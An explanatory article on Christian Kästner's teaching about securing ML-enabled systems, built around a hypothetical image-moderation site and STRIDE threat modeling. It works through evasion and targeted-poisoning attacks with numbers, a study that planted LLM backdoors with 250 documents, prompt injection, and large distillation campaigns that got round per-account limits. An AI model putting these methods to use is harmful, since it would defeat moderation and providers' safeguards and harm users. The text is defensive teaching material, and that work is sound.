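# Christian Kästner on threat modeling and the security of systems built with machine learning

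## Kästner's book and course, and the security terms they use

Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), studies ML-enabled systems, which are software products that combine one or more machine-learned models with user accounts, databases, servers and ordinary code. Every machine-learned model makes some mistakes, and attackers can look for them to harm a product that relies on the model. Kästner concludes that developers should assume an attacker can fool the model, and should rely mostly on the design of the rest of the system for security.

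Kästner came to the subject as a software engineer. He directs CMU's PhD program in software engineering, and his earlier research dealt with software analysis and programs that users can configure in many ways. According to his biography for the talk *From Models to Systems* (2025), he "never cared much about machine learning as a topic in itself" and would not mind another AI winter. In a January 2025 interview with Paderborn University, he said that he tried to persuade colleagues to teach the engineering of products with machine learning, and that when nobody did, he and a colleague taught it themselves. His background shows in the security methods he teaches, most of which are older than the products he applies them to. One of these methods is threat modeling, a systematic analysis of a whole system's design for ways someone could attack it.

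### The book, the course and Eunsuk Kang's share in them

Kästner has co-taught the course "Machine Learning in Production" since 2019. It led to a textbook of the same name, which MIT Press published in April 2025 and which is also free online. The chapter *Security and Privacy* contains most of his teaching on security. It builds on the premise of the preceding chapter, *Safety*, that models are unreliable components and safety is a property of the whole system. The online text of the security chapter dates from June 2024, so the lecture slides and course schedules are a better guide to later changes.

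Kästner writes for software engineers and data scientists. A slide in *Security and Privacy*, a spring 2025 lecture in Machine Learning in Production, reads "We can't all be security experts"; students should learn the basic principles, avoid common pitfalls and know how to talk to experts. The chapter is therefore a survey. For encryption or login systems, Kästner advises developers to use well-tested standard libraries and bring in specialists.

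Part of the credit belongs to Eunsuk Kang, Kästner's co-lecturer. The title slide of the 2020 lecture, *Security, Adversarial Learning, and Privacy*, lists Kästner "with slides from Eunsuk Kang", and the 2022 lecture, *Security and Privacy*, lists only Kang. Kästner told Paderborn University that working with Kang strongly influenced his thinking. The book's advice to assume that all components "may be compromised at one point or another" appears word for word on one of Kang's slides. The slides do not show who first had which idea, so "Kästner's view" is partly shorthand for a view the two taught together.

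The lecture's main argument stayed the same between 2020 and spring 2025, though the later version covers more topics. Both versions start from the same definitions of security, use a college admission system as an example, and warn that an attacker may find an easier way in than the model, such as a default password nobody changed. Both also contain the instruction "Assume ML component is likely vulnerable". The 2025 lecture adds prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in the data that a language model reads so that the model follows them instead of the developer's instructions. It also covers the principle of zero trust (each component treats input from the others as potentially malicious), discusses model stealing more fully, and has a much longer part on privacy.

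The 2020 lecture included a long excursion on robustness, the property that all inputs within a given distance of an input receive the same prediction. The lecturers then stated on a slide that "security is more than model robustness" and that "defenses go beyond hardening models", where hardening means making the model itself more resistant to attack. By 2025 they had removed both the excursion and the slide. Perhaps they no longer wanted to spend so much time on robustness only to set it aside, though a simpler explanation may be that they needed room for prompt injection and privacy.

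The larger change came in the following academic year, when the course took up agents, which are language models that choose and call tools, such as email or a database, to carry out a task. The autumn 2025 schedule in CMU's *Machine Learning in Production (17-445/17-645/17-745)* (2025) still had a single lecture on security and privacy, followed two days later by a lab on agent security. In spring 2026 Kästner taught the course with Claire Le Goues, and CMU's *Machine Learning in Production (17-445/17-645/17-745) / AI Engineering (11-695)* (2026) lists two lectures, "ML Security" and "System Security". A lab on agents and MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools and data) comes between them, and an assignment called "MCP and Security" follows. The required reading for the second lecture describes how such a connection can leak an entire database.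 The two lectures return to the division on the opening slide of 2020, which put model-level and system-level security in separate columns.

### An image-sharing site and its security requirements

The book's chapter works through the example of a social site, like Pinterest or Instagram, that lets people post images and wants to filter out depictions of violence and calls for violence. Human moderators are expensive and cannot keep up with the volume, so the site uses two models. It has trained an image classifier to detect violence in the pictures, and it uses a large language model to detect calls for violence in any text that appears in them.

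For such a site, "secure" has no meaning until its developers decide what to protect. Each such decision is a security requirement, a statement of what must stay true of a system even when someone attacks it. Kästner sorts requirements into the three classes that security textbooks commonly use.

Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read data. An ordinary requirement for the site is that only the people a user selects can see that user's private post. A less obvious requirement, which comes from machine learning, is that nobody should be able to recover the classifier's training images from the model, because they include forbidden images, some of which may contain private information about a user who was once harassed. The site also has reason to keep the model's inner workings and the language model's exact prompt secret, because someone who knows them can more easily design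 an image that narrowly avoids detection.

Integrity means that only authorized people can change data. On the site, only the person who posted an image and the authorized moderators may alter or delete it, and nobody may post a call for violence in someone else's name. A requirement specific to machine learning is that instructions hidden in the text of an image must not cause the language model to delete user accounts. An attacker may be able to break this requirement with just a well-chosen sentence, whereas breaking the ordinary ones might take a stolen password.

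Availability means that the service works when people need it. The site should keep checking new images even if someone tries to overload the moderation service with a flood of them, because an overload would leave other violent posts online for longer. Kästner also counts it as a loss of availability if an attacker corrupts the classifier so that it flags almost nothing, almost everything, or images at random, since the site then has no usable moderation even if its servers are running perfectly.

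The classes are a little harder to apply to models. *Security and Privacy* treats uploading a violent image that the classifier misses as an integrity attack, even though the uploader has changed nobody else's data. This fits the wider definition at the start of the chapter, where an integrity attack manipulates "data or decisions by the system". Corrupting training data can be an attack on integrity or availability, depending on whether the attacker wants one particular wrong answer or a useless model. It would be a mistake to spend long on such borderline cases. Kästner advises writing the requirements down, because those about models are easier to overlook than the obvious ones about who may read or edit a post.

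Kästner warns that developers cannot ensure many security properties at the level of the model alone, and that some may not be realistic at all. The account-deletion example shows why the wording of a requirement matters. "The language model never obeys hidden instructions" would have to hold for the model's behavior on every text that anyone might write. Developers can instead require of the system that "no text in an image can lead to the deletion of an account", and meet that requirement by never giving the moderation software permission to delete accounts.

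The same chapter covers privacy, which concerns people's control over what others learn about them. A company can violate its users' privacy without any attacker being involved, for instance by selling their phone numbers without their consent.

### What machine learning adds to ordinary security

Kästner uses the term attacker for anyone who wants to interfere with the system, and he lists several possible motives. Attackers may want credit card numbers to sell or private photos for blackmail. They may also want to get someone arrested by planting illegal material in that person's account, drive users to a competitor, or expose a company's secrets for a political cause. Developers put up defenses such as passwords, permissions and encryption, and a gap in those defenses is called a vulnerability.

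Some vulnerabilities are programming errors, but often the design was inadequate from the start. Kästner's examples of inadequate design are sending unencrypted information over a public network, setting a default administrator password, and "relying on an unreliable machine-learned model for critical security tasks". On this view, a developer who lets a classifier alone decide something critical has made a design mistake, even if the classifier is excellent and every line of code is correct.

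Machine learning also adds places to attack. A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can interact with or influence it. For an ordinary image site, these are mostly the points where the site accepts data or requests, such as the login page and the upload form. An ML-enabled system also has training data, labels, prompts and models to protect, as well as telemetry, the data a running product collects about its use. In Kästner's example, the site uses telemetry to add images to its training data. It labels an image violent if several users report it, and benign if many people share it and nobody reports it.

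That makes the "report" button part of the attack surface. Even if the site's access controls prevent users from editing the classifier or the training database, a group of users can change what the next version of the classifier learns by reporting harmless pictures as violent. The site also trains on a public dataset of violent images, which an attacker could contribute to without visiting the site. Kästner calls this indirect access, and it is why he wants developers to ask who can influence each kind of data as well as who can open the file.

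Machine-learned models also lack an exact specification. A developer can state the rule for private posts in a sentence, and a tester can check the software against it. Nobody can write a rule in terms of pixels that separates violent images from harmless ones, and organizations disagree about which images count as violent. Developers therefore train a model on labeled examples to approximate a rule they never had. In *Safety*, Kästner even doubts that developers can always say what "correct" would mean for a model. Better data and more training reduce the number of wrong predictions but do not provide a standard for showing that none are left. The known attacks on models mostly exploit the lack of an exact specification or the access to data that training requires.

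### The world outside the software, and the defender's disadvantage

Software handles accounts, files and network messages, and the people and objects behind them reach it only through devices such as keyboards, cameras and fingerprint readers. Kästner insists that a security analysis has to include the world beyond those devices, because many attacks take place there. An attacker can fake a fingerprint, listen in on an unencrypted connection, guess that a password is the name of its owner's partner, or walk into the server room and copy a hard drive. The 2020 lecture also includes bribing an insider. The software may be unable to distinguish a login with a stolen password from a login by the password's owner.

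The point also applies to moderation on the image site. Ten reports from ten accounts may come from ten offended people or from one person with ten accounts, and the software receives the same ten reports either way. The site's label "violent" records only that somebody pressed a button. Whether it is good evidence about the image depends on who pressed the button and why, which inspecting the model will not reveal.

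In any system, defenders also have to guard against every possible attack, while an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Machine-learning models make this imbalance worse. Kästner told Paderborn University that a model with 99.9% accuracy still makes a mistake once in 1,000 times, and that nobody can really predict when. At that rate, a site that checks a million images a day would make about 1,000 wrong decisions daily. The accuracy figure is also an average over ordinary images, whereas an attacker can keep altering one picture until the classifier accepts it. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand a deliberate attack.

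The lectures qualify the saying that one weakness is enough. The saying holds fully for a system in which a flaw in any part exposes everything else. If developers separate the parts and limit what each may do, an attacker who fools the classifier can get a violent image onto the site but still needs another weakness to reach anyone's password or credit card number. Attackers also have limited time and money, and a question for students in the 2020 lecture is how a design could make abuse take more of either or make it less valuable. Kästner and Kang teach students to aim for less risk because perfect security is usually out of reach.

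## How attackers exploit models, training data and predictions

Kästner's chapter and lectures cover several attacks specific to products with machine-learned models. The attacks differ in what the attacker needs access to and which security requirement they violate.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker must reach | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Crafts an input that produces the prediction the attacker wants | The model's input | Integrity, or confidentiality if the model controls a login |
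| Targeted poisoning | Changes training data so that the model gets a chosen case wrong | Training data or labels | Integrity |
| Untargeted poisoning | Changes training data so that the model becomes inaccurate in general | Training data or labels | Availability |
| Model extraction | Trains a copy on the model's answers | The model's input and its answers | Confidentiality of the model |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data from the model | The model's input and its answers | Confidentiality of the training data |
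| Membership inference | Finds out whether a particular example was in the training data | The model's input and its answers | Confidentiality of the training data |
| Prompt injection | Places instructions in data that a language model reads | Any text the model reads | Any of the three |

If a product accepts uploads, learns from its users and shows them predictions, an attacker can attempt all of these attacks without a stolen password.

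### Evasion

A model that detects violent images learns a boundary between violent and harmless images from training examples. This boundary only approximates the intended one, which nobody can write down. The model makes mistakes where the two boundaries differ, and in an evasion attack, the attacker searches for such a mistake.

*Security and Privacy* expresses the attacker's search as a formula. Let f be the model and o the prediction the attacker wants. In the simplest case, the attacker can use any input i for which f(i) = o. More often, the attacker starts from an existing input x, such as a particular violent picture, and looks for a change δ that people will barely notice but for which f(x + δ) = o. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

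For example, a hypothetical filter describes each image by two numbers, a and b, and blocks the image if 2a + b − 3 is positive. A violent picture with a = 1.2 and b = 0.8 scores 0.2, so the filter blocks it. If an attacker edits the picture to lower a to 1.09, the score falls to −0.02 and the filter lets it through. The edited picture is just as violent, so it has crossed the model's boundary but not the intended one.

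An attacker who knows the formula can see that a counts twice as much as b, and is therefore the better number to lower. For a neural network, the gradient gives the same information by showing how fast the score changes with each part of the input. An attacker who doesn't know the formula but sees the score can find this out with two tests. Lowering a by 0.05 brings the score down to 0.1, while lowering b by 0.05 brings it down only to 0.15. If the filter reports just "blocked", both tests return the same answer and the attacker learns almost nothing. This is why Kästner advises against giving users exact confidence scores.

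Real images consist of many more than two numbers, which helps the attacker. If a filter added up 10,000 pixel values with a weight of 0.01 each, lowering every pixel by 0.002 would also take 0.2 off the score, and nobody would see the difference.

The best-known defense inside the model is adversarial training. Developers search for adversarial examples, add them to the training data with the correct labels, and retrain the model. Suppose this changes the invented filter's rule to 2a + b − 2.9. The edited picture now scores 0.08, so the filter blocks it. But the attacker can lower a further, to 1.04, and the picture scores −0.02 again and passes. The filter also blocks a harmless picture with a = 1 and b = 0.95, which used to pass but now scores 0.05. A neural network can bend its boundary around the new example instead of shifting all of it, so the side effects may be smaller. Kästner still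 expects developers to face such trade-offs between security and accuracy.

Input sanitation removes details that should not matter before an image reaches the model, for instance by reducing the number of colors or smoothing the image. This can destroy a carefully tuned perturbation δ, but it also leaves the model with less information about legitimate images. Developers can also run several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

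Developers can also build defenses into the system. They can limit how many images an account may submit, which slows the attacker's search. They can also use redundant information. In Kästner's example, a shop's checkout reads the barcode on a bag and checks the contents with a camera, so a thief who sticks the barcode for bananas on a bag of almonds has to fool the camera as well. Kästner's co-lecturer Eunsuk Kang co-wrote a similar proposal in 2019 for road signs that carry a second, machine-readable code. Redundancy helps only if the attacker does not control both sources. A user who uploads a picture controls every pixel and all the text in it, so the second source would have to come from outside the picture, such as the account's history.

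In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) described four layers in Facebook's spam defenses. The first looks for automated activity, the second checks whether the account obtained its access legitimately, and the third looks for behavior unlike that of normal users. The fourth uses models to classify content, and these models are what most academic attacks target. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer stopped them, so a failed attempt gives little guidance for the next one.

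Kästner wrote in June 2024 that nearly all sophisticated evasion attacks on specific models had come from academics showing such attacks were feasible. Researchers had fooled face recognition with makeup and glasses, and traffic-sign classifiers with stickers. Actual attackers had used cruder methods for years, such as misspelling words that spam filters detect.

The 2022 paper has the best evidence for this contrast. Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords, and Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages from July 2022 that a commercial detector had been unsure about and had passed to human analysts. In 100 pages that looked like possible adversarial examples, the most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20), none of which requires a gradient. The researchers admit that they cannot prove how anyone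 made a given page. The study is good evidence that simple tricks were common, but its sample leaves out pages that the detector confidently accepted. Those would include the most successful attacks, so the study is weaker evidence that sophisticated tricks were rare.

The same paper contains a warning about relying on query limits. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them all. Four teams succeeded, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team of two spent the full 42 days on the task, so its 320 queries averaged fewer than eight a day. A limit strict enough to stop the fourth team's automated search would not have affected the winners, who relied on their knowledge of web pages. However, the detectors returned exact probabilities, which made the search easier for everyone.

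### Poisoning

A poisoning attack happens earlier, during training. The attacker may contribute to a public dataset, take a job labeling data, or use the product in a way that creates misleading telemetry. On the image-sharing site, attackers can do this by reporting or sharing pictures.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model useless. The spring 2025 lecture *Security and Privacy* cites a 2017 result by Jacob Steinhardt, in which poisoning 3% of the training data reduced accuracy by 11%. For a million training images, 3% is 30,000 bad images, which is a lot of work for an attacker who has to upload and report each one.

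A targeted attack can need far fewer planted images. Suppose a site's classifier gives each new image the majority label of the five most similar images in its training data. An attacker wants the site to take down a harmless protest photo, and the five training images nearest to it are all labeled harmless. The attacker makes three pictures that resemble the photo more closely than any of those five, uploads them, and reports them as violent from another account. After the next training run, the photo's five nearest neighbors include the three planted pictures, so the majority label is "violent". With only two planted pictures, it would still be "harmless". Predictions for images unlike the photo stay the same, so the developers' usual accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the attack.

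Defenses in the model try to discard outliers or use learning methods that reduce the influence of single examples. The planted pictures are difficult to catch this way because they look like ordinary photos and differ from similar ones only in their label. Filtering can also remove honest data. If many users start posting a new kind of image, the first examples will look like outliers too.

The system's defenses limit who can influence a label. If the site accepts a single report as proof of violence, the attacker in the example needs one account to upload the pictures and one to report them. If the site requires five reporters per image, the attacker needs five reporting accounts, which can all report the same three pictures. If it also counts only one report per account across very similar images, the attacker needs 15 reporting accounts. Requiring the accounts to be a year old would make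 each of them more expensive to obtain. These rules also make the site learn more slowly from honest reports, since a violent image that only four people report no longer enters the training data. None of them prevents attacks through the sharing route, which needs its own rules.

Kästner also recommends recording where each piece of training data came from. If the site later discovers that an account was malicious, its developers can remove that account's data and retrain the model. Such records may conflict with promises of anonymity.

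Most of the real incidents in the chapter are crude. In 2015, an anti-virus company alleged that a competitor had uploaded harmless files labeled as viruses to a shared collection to cause false alarms. In 2016, within 24 hours of the release of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, some users had taught it to make antisemitic statements.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker doesn't need to contribute an enormous amount of text to poison a language model, even though these models learn from enormous collections of web text. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training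 text. The documents were meant to install a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when a certain trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The attack's success depended much more on the number of documents than on their share of the text. The team found the same pattern when it poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behavior as an assistant. In those tests, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

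This does not contradict the 3% figure from 2017, because the two attacks have different goals. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy on all inputs has to counteract all of the legitimate data, whereas almost none of that data contains a rare trigger phrase. The study assumes that the attacker can get the documents into the training data, and its largest model is small by the standards of 2026. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Despite these limits, the study undermines the idea that a large dataset dilutes a small attack. Developers can judge the risk by asking whether a stranger could contribute 250 documents, which is probably possible for text collected from the public web.

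### Extraction

An attacker who can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs may still be able to copy it. The attacker collects many pairs of inputs and outputs and trains another model, the surrogate, to imitate the original. If the invented image filter reveals its scores, three queries are enough for an exact copy. The input (0, 0) returns −3, (1, 0) returns −1 and (0, 1) returns −2, and subtracting the first score from the other two gives the weights 2 and 1. Copying a neural network takes far more queries, and the copy is only approximate.

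An attacker who has copied a model can sell the copy as a product or use it to practice attacks. With a copy of the moderation model, for example, they can test thousands of edits to a violent picture without a query limit and upload only the version that gets past the copy.

Kästner gives a historical example from 2011, when Google suspected Microsoft of copying its search results. Google set up fake results for nonsense queries such as "hiybbprqag", and a few weeks later Microsoft's Bing returned the same results. Nobody else had a reason to connect that word with those pages, so the test was strong evidence of copying. It could not show how much Bing's results for ordinary queries depended on Google's.

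Nearly all of the defenses are in the system around the model. Developers can keep a model internal, limit or charge for queries, and watch for unusual patterns of use. They can also add noise to predictions, but this makes the predictions less accurate for honest users. Secrecy offers limited protection because many products exist to show people predictions. A search engine has to display its results, and a user whose post disappears can infer what the moderation model decided.

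In June 2024 Kästner knew of few public cases of extraction, but suspected that it was common among competitors and often went undetected. AI companies have since reported it on a very large scale under the name distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of covertly distilling its model Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

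According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic told two US senators in June that actors linked to Alibaba had held over 28.8 million conversations with Claude between April 22 and June 5, through almost 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged about 26 conversations a day, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would hardly have slowed the campaign. To detect it, the defender has to notice that thousands of accounts belong together. In the earlier cases, Anthropic did this partly through shared payment methods and synchronized timing.

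In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies and recommended better detection, sharing of evidence between providers, and subtly altered answers for suspected copiers. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce had already denied that Chinese companies distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much the Chinese AI sector as a whole depends on distillation.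 But these doubts are mainly about how important distillation is. The accounts of how it happened are detailed enough that Kästner's sentence about few public cases is out of date, and his suspicion looks right, at least for language models sold through an API (an interface that lets other programs query the model).

Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that new methods had cut the data that copiers obtain by around 90 to 99%. The figure refers to the model's reasoning, which is the text it writes before answering. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as counting "reasoning tokens", or pieces of that text.

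Hiding a model's reasoning weakens copies trained on its output but doesn't prevent capable ones. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 许 reported Anthropic's own test on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks. A model trained on Claude's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the tasks, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%.

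The defenses also burden legitimate customers. On several recent models, new API accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation that contains reasoning, and Anthropic acknowledges on a help page that such edits have legitimate uses. According to 许, the company also said it had turned away enough paying traffic to lose meaningful revenue.

Copiers can also buy a model's outputs from third parties or turn to another company's model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that buying conversations from third parties is harder to stop than direct querying, since the customer who held the conversation may have done nothing unusual. At the end of October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered allegations that two of the accused companies had used outputs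 from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. If the allegations are true, Anthropic's safeguards partly shifted the copying to OpenAI.

### Inversion, membership inference and prompt injection

Attackers use model inversion to try to recover the training data behind a prediction. Models can memorize parts of their training data and tend to be more confident on inputs near it, so their confidence scores can reveal what they were trained on. Academic researchers have reconstructed approximate photos of people from a face recognition model. Developers can defend the model by reducing memorization or using differential privacy, a family of methods that add noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single training example, though this reduces accuracy somewhat. In the wider system, they can round confidence scores, limit queries and, most importantly, anonymize the data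 before training, so that even a successful reconstruction reveals little.

Membership inference attacks try to determine only whether a particular example was in the training data. That alone can be harmful. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain illness, an attacker who learns that someone's record was included also learns their diagnosis. The defenses are largely the same as for inversion, but removing names helps less against an attacker who already has the record and only wants to know whether the hospital used it. As of June 2024, Kästner knew of no malicious use of either attack outside research.

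Prompt injection works because a language model receives its developer's instructions and other people's data as one stream of text. Attackers used to hide database commands in web forms in a similar way, until programmers solved the problem by strictly separating commands from data. Ordinary language has no fixed grammar that would allow the same separation. Most defenses around the model's input and output are other models meant to detect injections, and developers have to update them as attackers find new wordings. At the system level, Kästner advises keeping secrets out of the model's training data and asking an authorized user to confirm before software acts on the model's output. Companies under commercial pressure have also tried prompt injection. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used it to try to convince Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

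## Threat modeling step by step, and the design that follows from it

Few developers can defend a product against every attack, so they have to decide which attacks matter most. Kästner's method for this is threat modeling, which he divides into five stages in *Security and Privacy*. Developers work out who might attack and what they can do, draw the system's structure, search the drawing for threats, judge the risks and choose defenses, and finally build and test them. He recommends doing this early in the design, though developers can also use it to audit a finished product.

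### Attackers and the structure of the system

Kästner contrasts two kinds of attackers on the image-sharing site. Teenagers try one edited picture after another until something gets past the filter, so they can brag about it. Hackers working for a state want to undermine trust in democracy, and they have money, patience and knowledge of sophisticated attacks. The hackers are harder to stop, but developers may worry more about the teenagers if they think teenagers are much more likely to attack.

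The 2025 lecture *Security and Privacy* gives a fuller profile of the attacker, covering goal, incentive, knowledge, possible actions and resources. A teenager might know only whether the site accepted a picture, and might give up after an evening. A state could run thousands of accounts for months and add images to the public dataset that the site trains on. A limit on uploads per account would therefore frustrate the teenager but barely slow the state.

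In the second stage, developers draw a data-flow diagram of the system's components, data stores and users, with arrows for the data that passes between them. They also mark trust boundaries, where data passes between parts they trust to different degrees.

On the image site's diagram, users are outside the main boundary, and their uploads cross it to reach the cloud service that runs the classifier. Users cannot query that service directly, but they can upload an image and see whether the site flags it. When other users share or report posts, the site turns those actions into labels in its training database. A training pipeline regularly builds a new classifier from this database, and the new classifier classifies the next uploads. The arrows therefore form a loop from the users through the training data and back to the users.

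The database also contains the public dataset and images that the site's moderators label by hand. Kästner wants the diagram to show everyone who can influence the data, including contributors to the public dataset.

Strangers chose the labels that pass along the arrow from the stored reports to the training database. Developers can easily misjudge this connection as internal because the site owns both ends. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) advised developers to assume that attackers have compromised both the training data and its provider. On the diagram, this puts a trust boundary in front of the training database, even for data from the company's own servers.

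### The STRIDE questions

For the third stage, Kästner teaches STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six threats. The analyst asks six questions about every component and connection in the diagram. The chapter works through one connection, the one users upload images over.

| Threat | Question | Kästner's example for image uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Can attackers pretend to be somebody else? | A user uploads images under another user's identity |
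| Tampering | Can attackers modify data? | Someone intercepts an image on its way to the site and changes it |
| Repudiation | Can people lie about what they did or did not do? | A user blocked for repeated violations denies having uploaded the images |
| Information disclosure | Can attackers see data they are not authorized to see? | A user obtains the classifier's precise confidence scores |
| Denial of service | Can attackers exhaust the resources the service needs? | One user overwhelms the site with many very large images |
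| Elevation of privilege | Can attackers do things they are not allowed to do? | Code hidden in an image runs on the server because of a bug in the software that reads image files |

Most of these threats have obvious defenses, such as requiring a login and keeping a log of uploads. Kästner recommends listing the threats anyway, so that somebody checks the defenses exist. He adds that this one connection has many more threats. Evasion is one of them, and it does not fit neatly under any of the six headings.

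Kästner applies the questions only to uploads, so the following answers, for the path from user reports to training data, are not his. An attacker could file reports from stolen accounts (spoofing) or change labels in the training database (tampering). A user could deny having filed false reports, which matters if the site wants to remove that user's labels (repudiation). Someone who posted an image could find out who reported it (information disclosure). A flood of reports could overwhelm the moderators (denial of service), and a bug in the report form could let a user write directly to the training database (elevation of privilege). Together, passwords, access controls, logs and limits on reports would help against all of these threats.

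None of these defenses would stop a group of real users from poisoning the training data by reporting a harmless picture as violent, each from their own account. They would not have impersonated anyone, altered a stored record or used a forbidden function. An analyst who reads "tampering" broadly might think of this attack, but the usual examples of tampering involve files and network connections and do not prompt the analyst to ask whether a permitted report is true.

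*TRACE* (2026) proposes a different threat-modeling method and criticizes STRIDE's categories for not covering who is acting or whether the action was authorized. Asking about authorization would not be enough here, because the site invites every user to report images and the harm comes from what the site later does with the reports.

The route through sharing can work without an attacker. If members of a closed group share violent pictures with each other and nobody reports them, the site labels the pictures benign. The classifier can also distort its own training data. If the site hides every image the classifier flags, users can't share the harmless ones, so the site never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. STRIDE's questions are about attackers, so they are unlikely to reveal either problem. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa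 and colleagues, 2020) lists feedback loops as a separate risk and repeats a rumor that Google once trained its translation system on pages the system had translated.

Students in the 2025 lecture learn that STRIDE can produce a long list of threats, many of them not critical, and can create a false sense of security because it does not guarantee that every threat is found. The first problem appears even in fairly small systems. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, studied a company's reporting software whose diagram had 46 elements. Asking six questions about each element would mean answering 276.

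The lecturers shorten the work by applying STRIDE only to untrusted connections. This makes the trust boundaries more important, because an analyst who treats the path from stored reports to training data as internal would skip it.

Experiments with students suggest that beginners also list many incorrect threats. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) asked 45 master's students, most of them new to such methods, to analyze a home-monitoring system in small teams. On average, only 40% of the threats a team listed were correct with one variant and 43% with the other. One team listed 70 threats, but only seven were correct. The researchers counted a threat as wrong if the students had not described it, so some of the errors were missing descriptions. In the original experiment, where teams were larger and had more time, about 60% of the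 threats were correct with each variant.

Mbaka and Tuma did not measure how many threats the students missed, so their results provide little evidence about completeness. But they found that teams identified fewer cases of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other threats. The gap in elevation of privilege is worrying for products in which software acts on a model's output.

The value of the diagram is also uncertain. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, gave 98 students lists that mixed real threats with invented ones. Students considered data-flow diagrams more useful when they also had sequence diagrams, which show the order of messages between components. But having both diagrams did not make them significantly better at telling real threats from invented ones. The students were checking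 a finished list, so the experiment did not test whether drawing a diagram helps people find threats.

### Ranking risks and paying for defenses

In the fourth stage, developers estimate how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do. They score both on a simple scale, such as low to high or 1 to 10, and rank the threats by the product of the two. According to Kästner, the concrete values "do not matter as long as risks are judged relative to each other".

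The ranking of threats can depend on the scale and on small differences in the scores. Suppose, as a made-up example, that developers score the likelihood and damage of two threats from 1 to 10 and multiply the two numbers. Teenagers sneaking violent pictures past the filter is likely (8) but does limited damage (3), for a score of 24. An attack that exposes everyone's private photos is unlikely (2) but disastrous (10), for a score of 20, so the teenagers rank first. On a scale from 1 to 3, the same judgments become 3 × 1 and 1 × 3, and the threats tie. Even on the longer scale, lowering the teenagers' likelihood from 8 to 6 would reverse the order, and it would be hard to prove that 8 is more accurate than 6.

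Kästner's remark holds when one threat is both more likely and more damaging than another, because it then cannot rank lower on any consistent scale. It fails when one threat is more likely and the other more damaging, which is when developers most need help. The order then depends on the size of the differences, which labels like "low" and "high" do not capture.

More detailed scoring does not solve the problem. In *STRIDE-AI* (2021), Mauri and Damiani compared two threats to an energy company's training data using DREAD, a method that averages five ratings. Spoofing scored 4.0 and tampering 4.4, so raising a single spoofing rating by two points would have tied them. The researchers note that such ratings are subjective and can be inconsistent.

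For very large systems, Microsoft now advises against multiplying the scores. Its *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* points out that a one-in-a-million failure may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. It recommends setting priorities by damage alone and using likelihood to choose the response. Staff can handle rare, severe failures by hand, while frequent failures need automated controls. Under this rule, the attack on private photos would come first.

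Microsoft's objection is strongest if developers estimate likelihood per upload. If they estimate how often an attack will succeed in a year, the number already reflects the size of the site. Ranking by damage alone also means that a problem that annoys users every day would always rank below a disaster that may never happen. Still, the rule prevents developers from dismissing a disaster by giving it a low likelihood score.

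Kästner does not want developers to add every possible defense. The image site could allow anonymous posts, require an account, ask for a phone number, or demand a picture of a passport. It could also add two-factor authentication and log people out quickly. Each step costs money, makes the software more complex and annoys users. A small photo site inside a company, a large social network and a bank should therefore choose differently, and product managers may have good reasons to resist a security expert's suggestions. Kästner advises developers to discuss these trade-offs openly and record their decisions.

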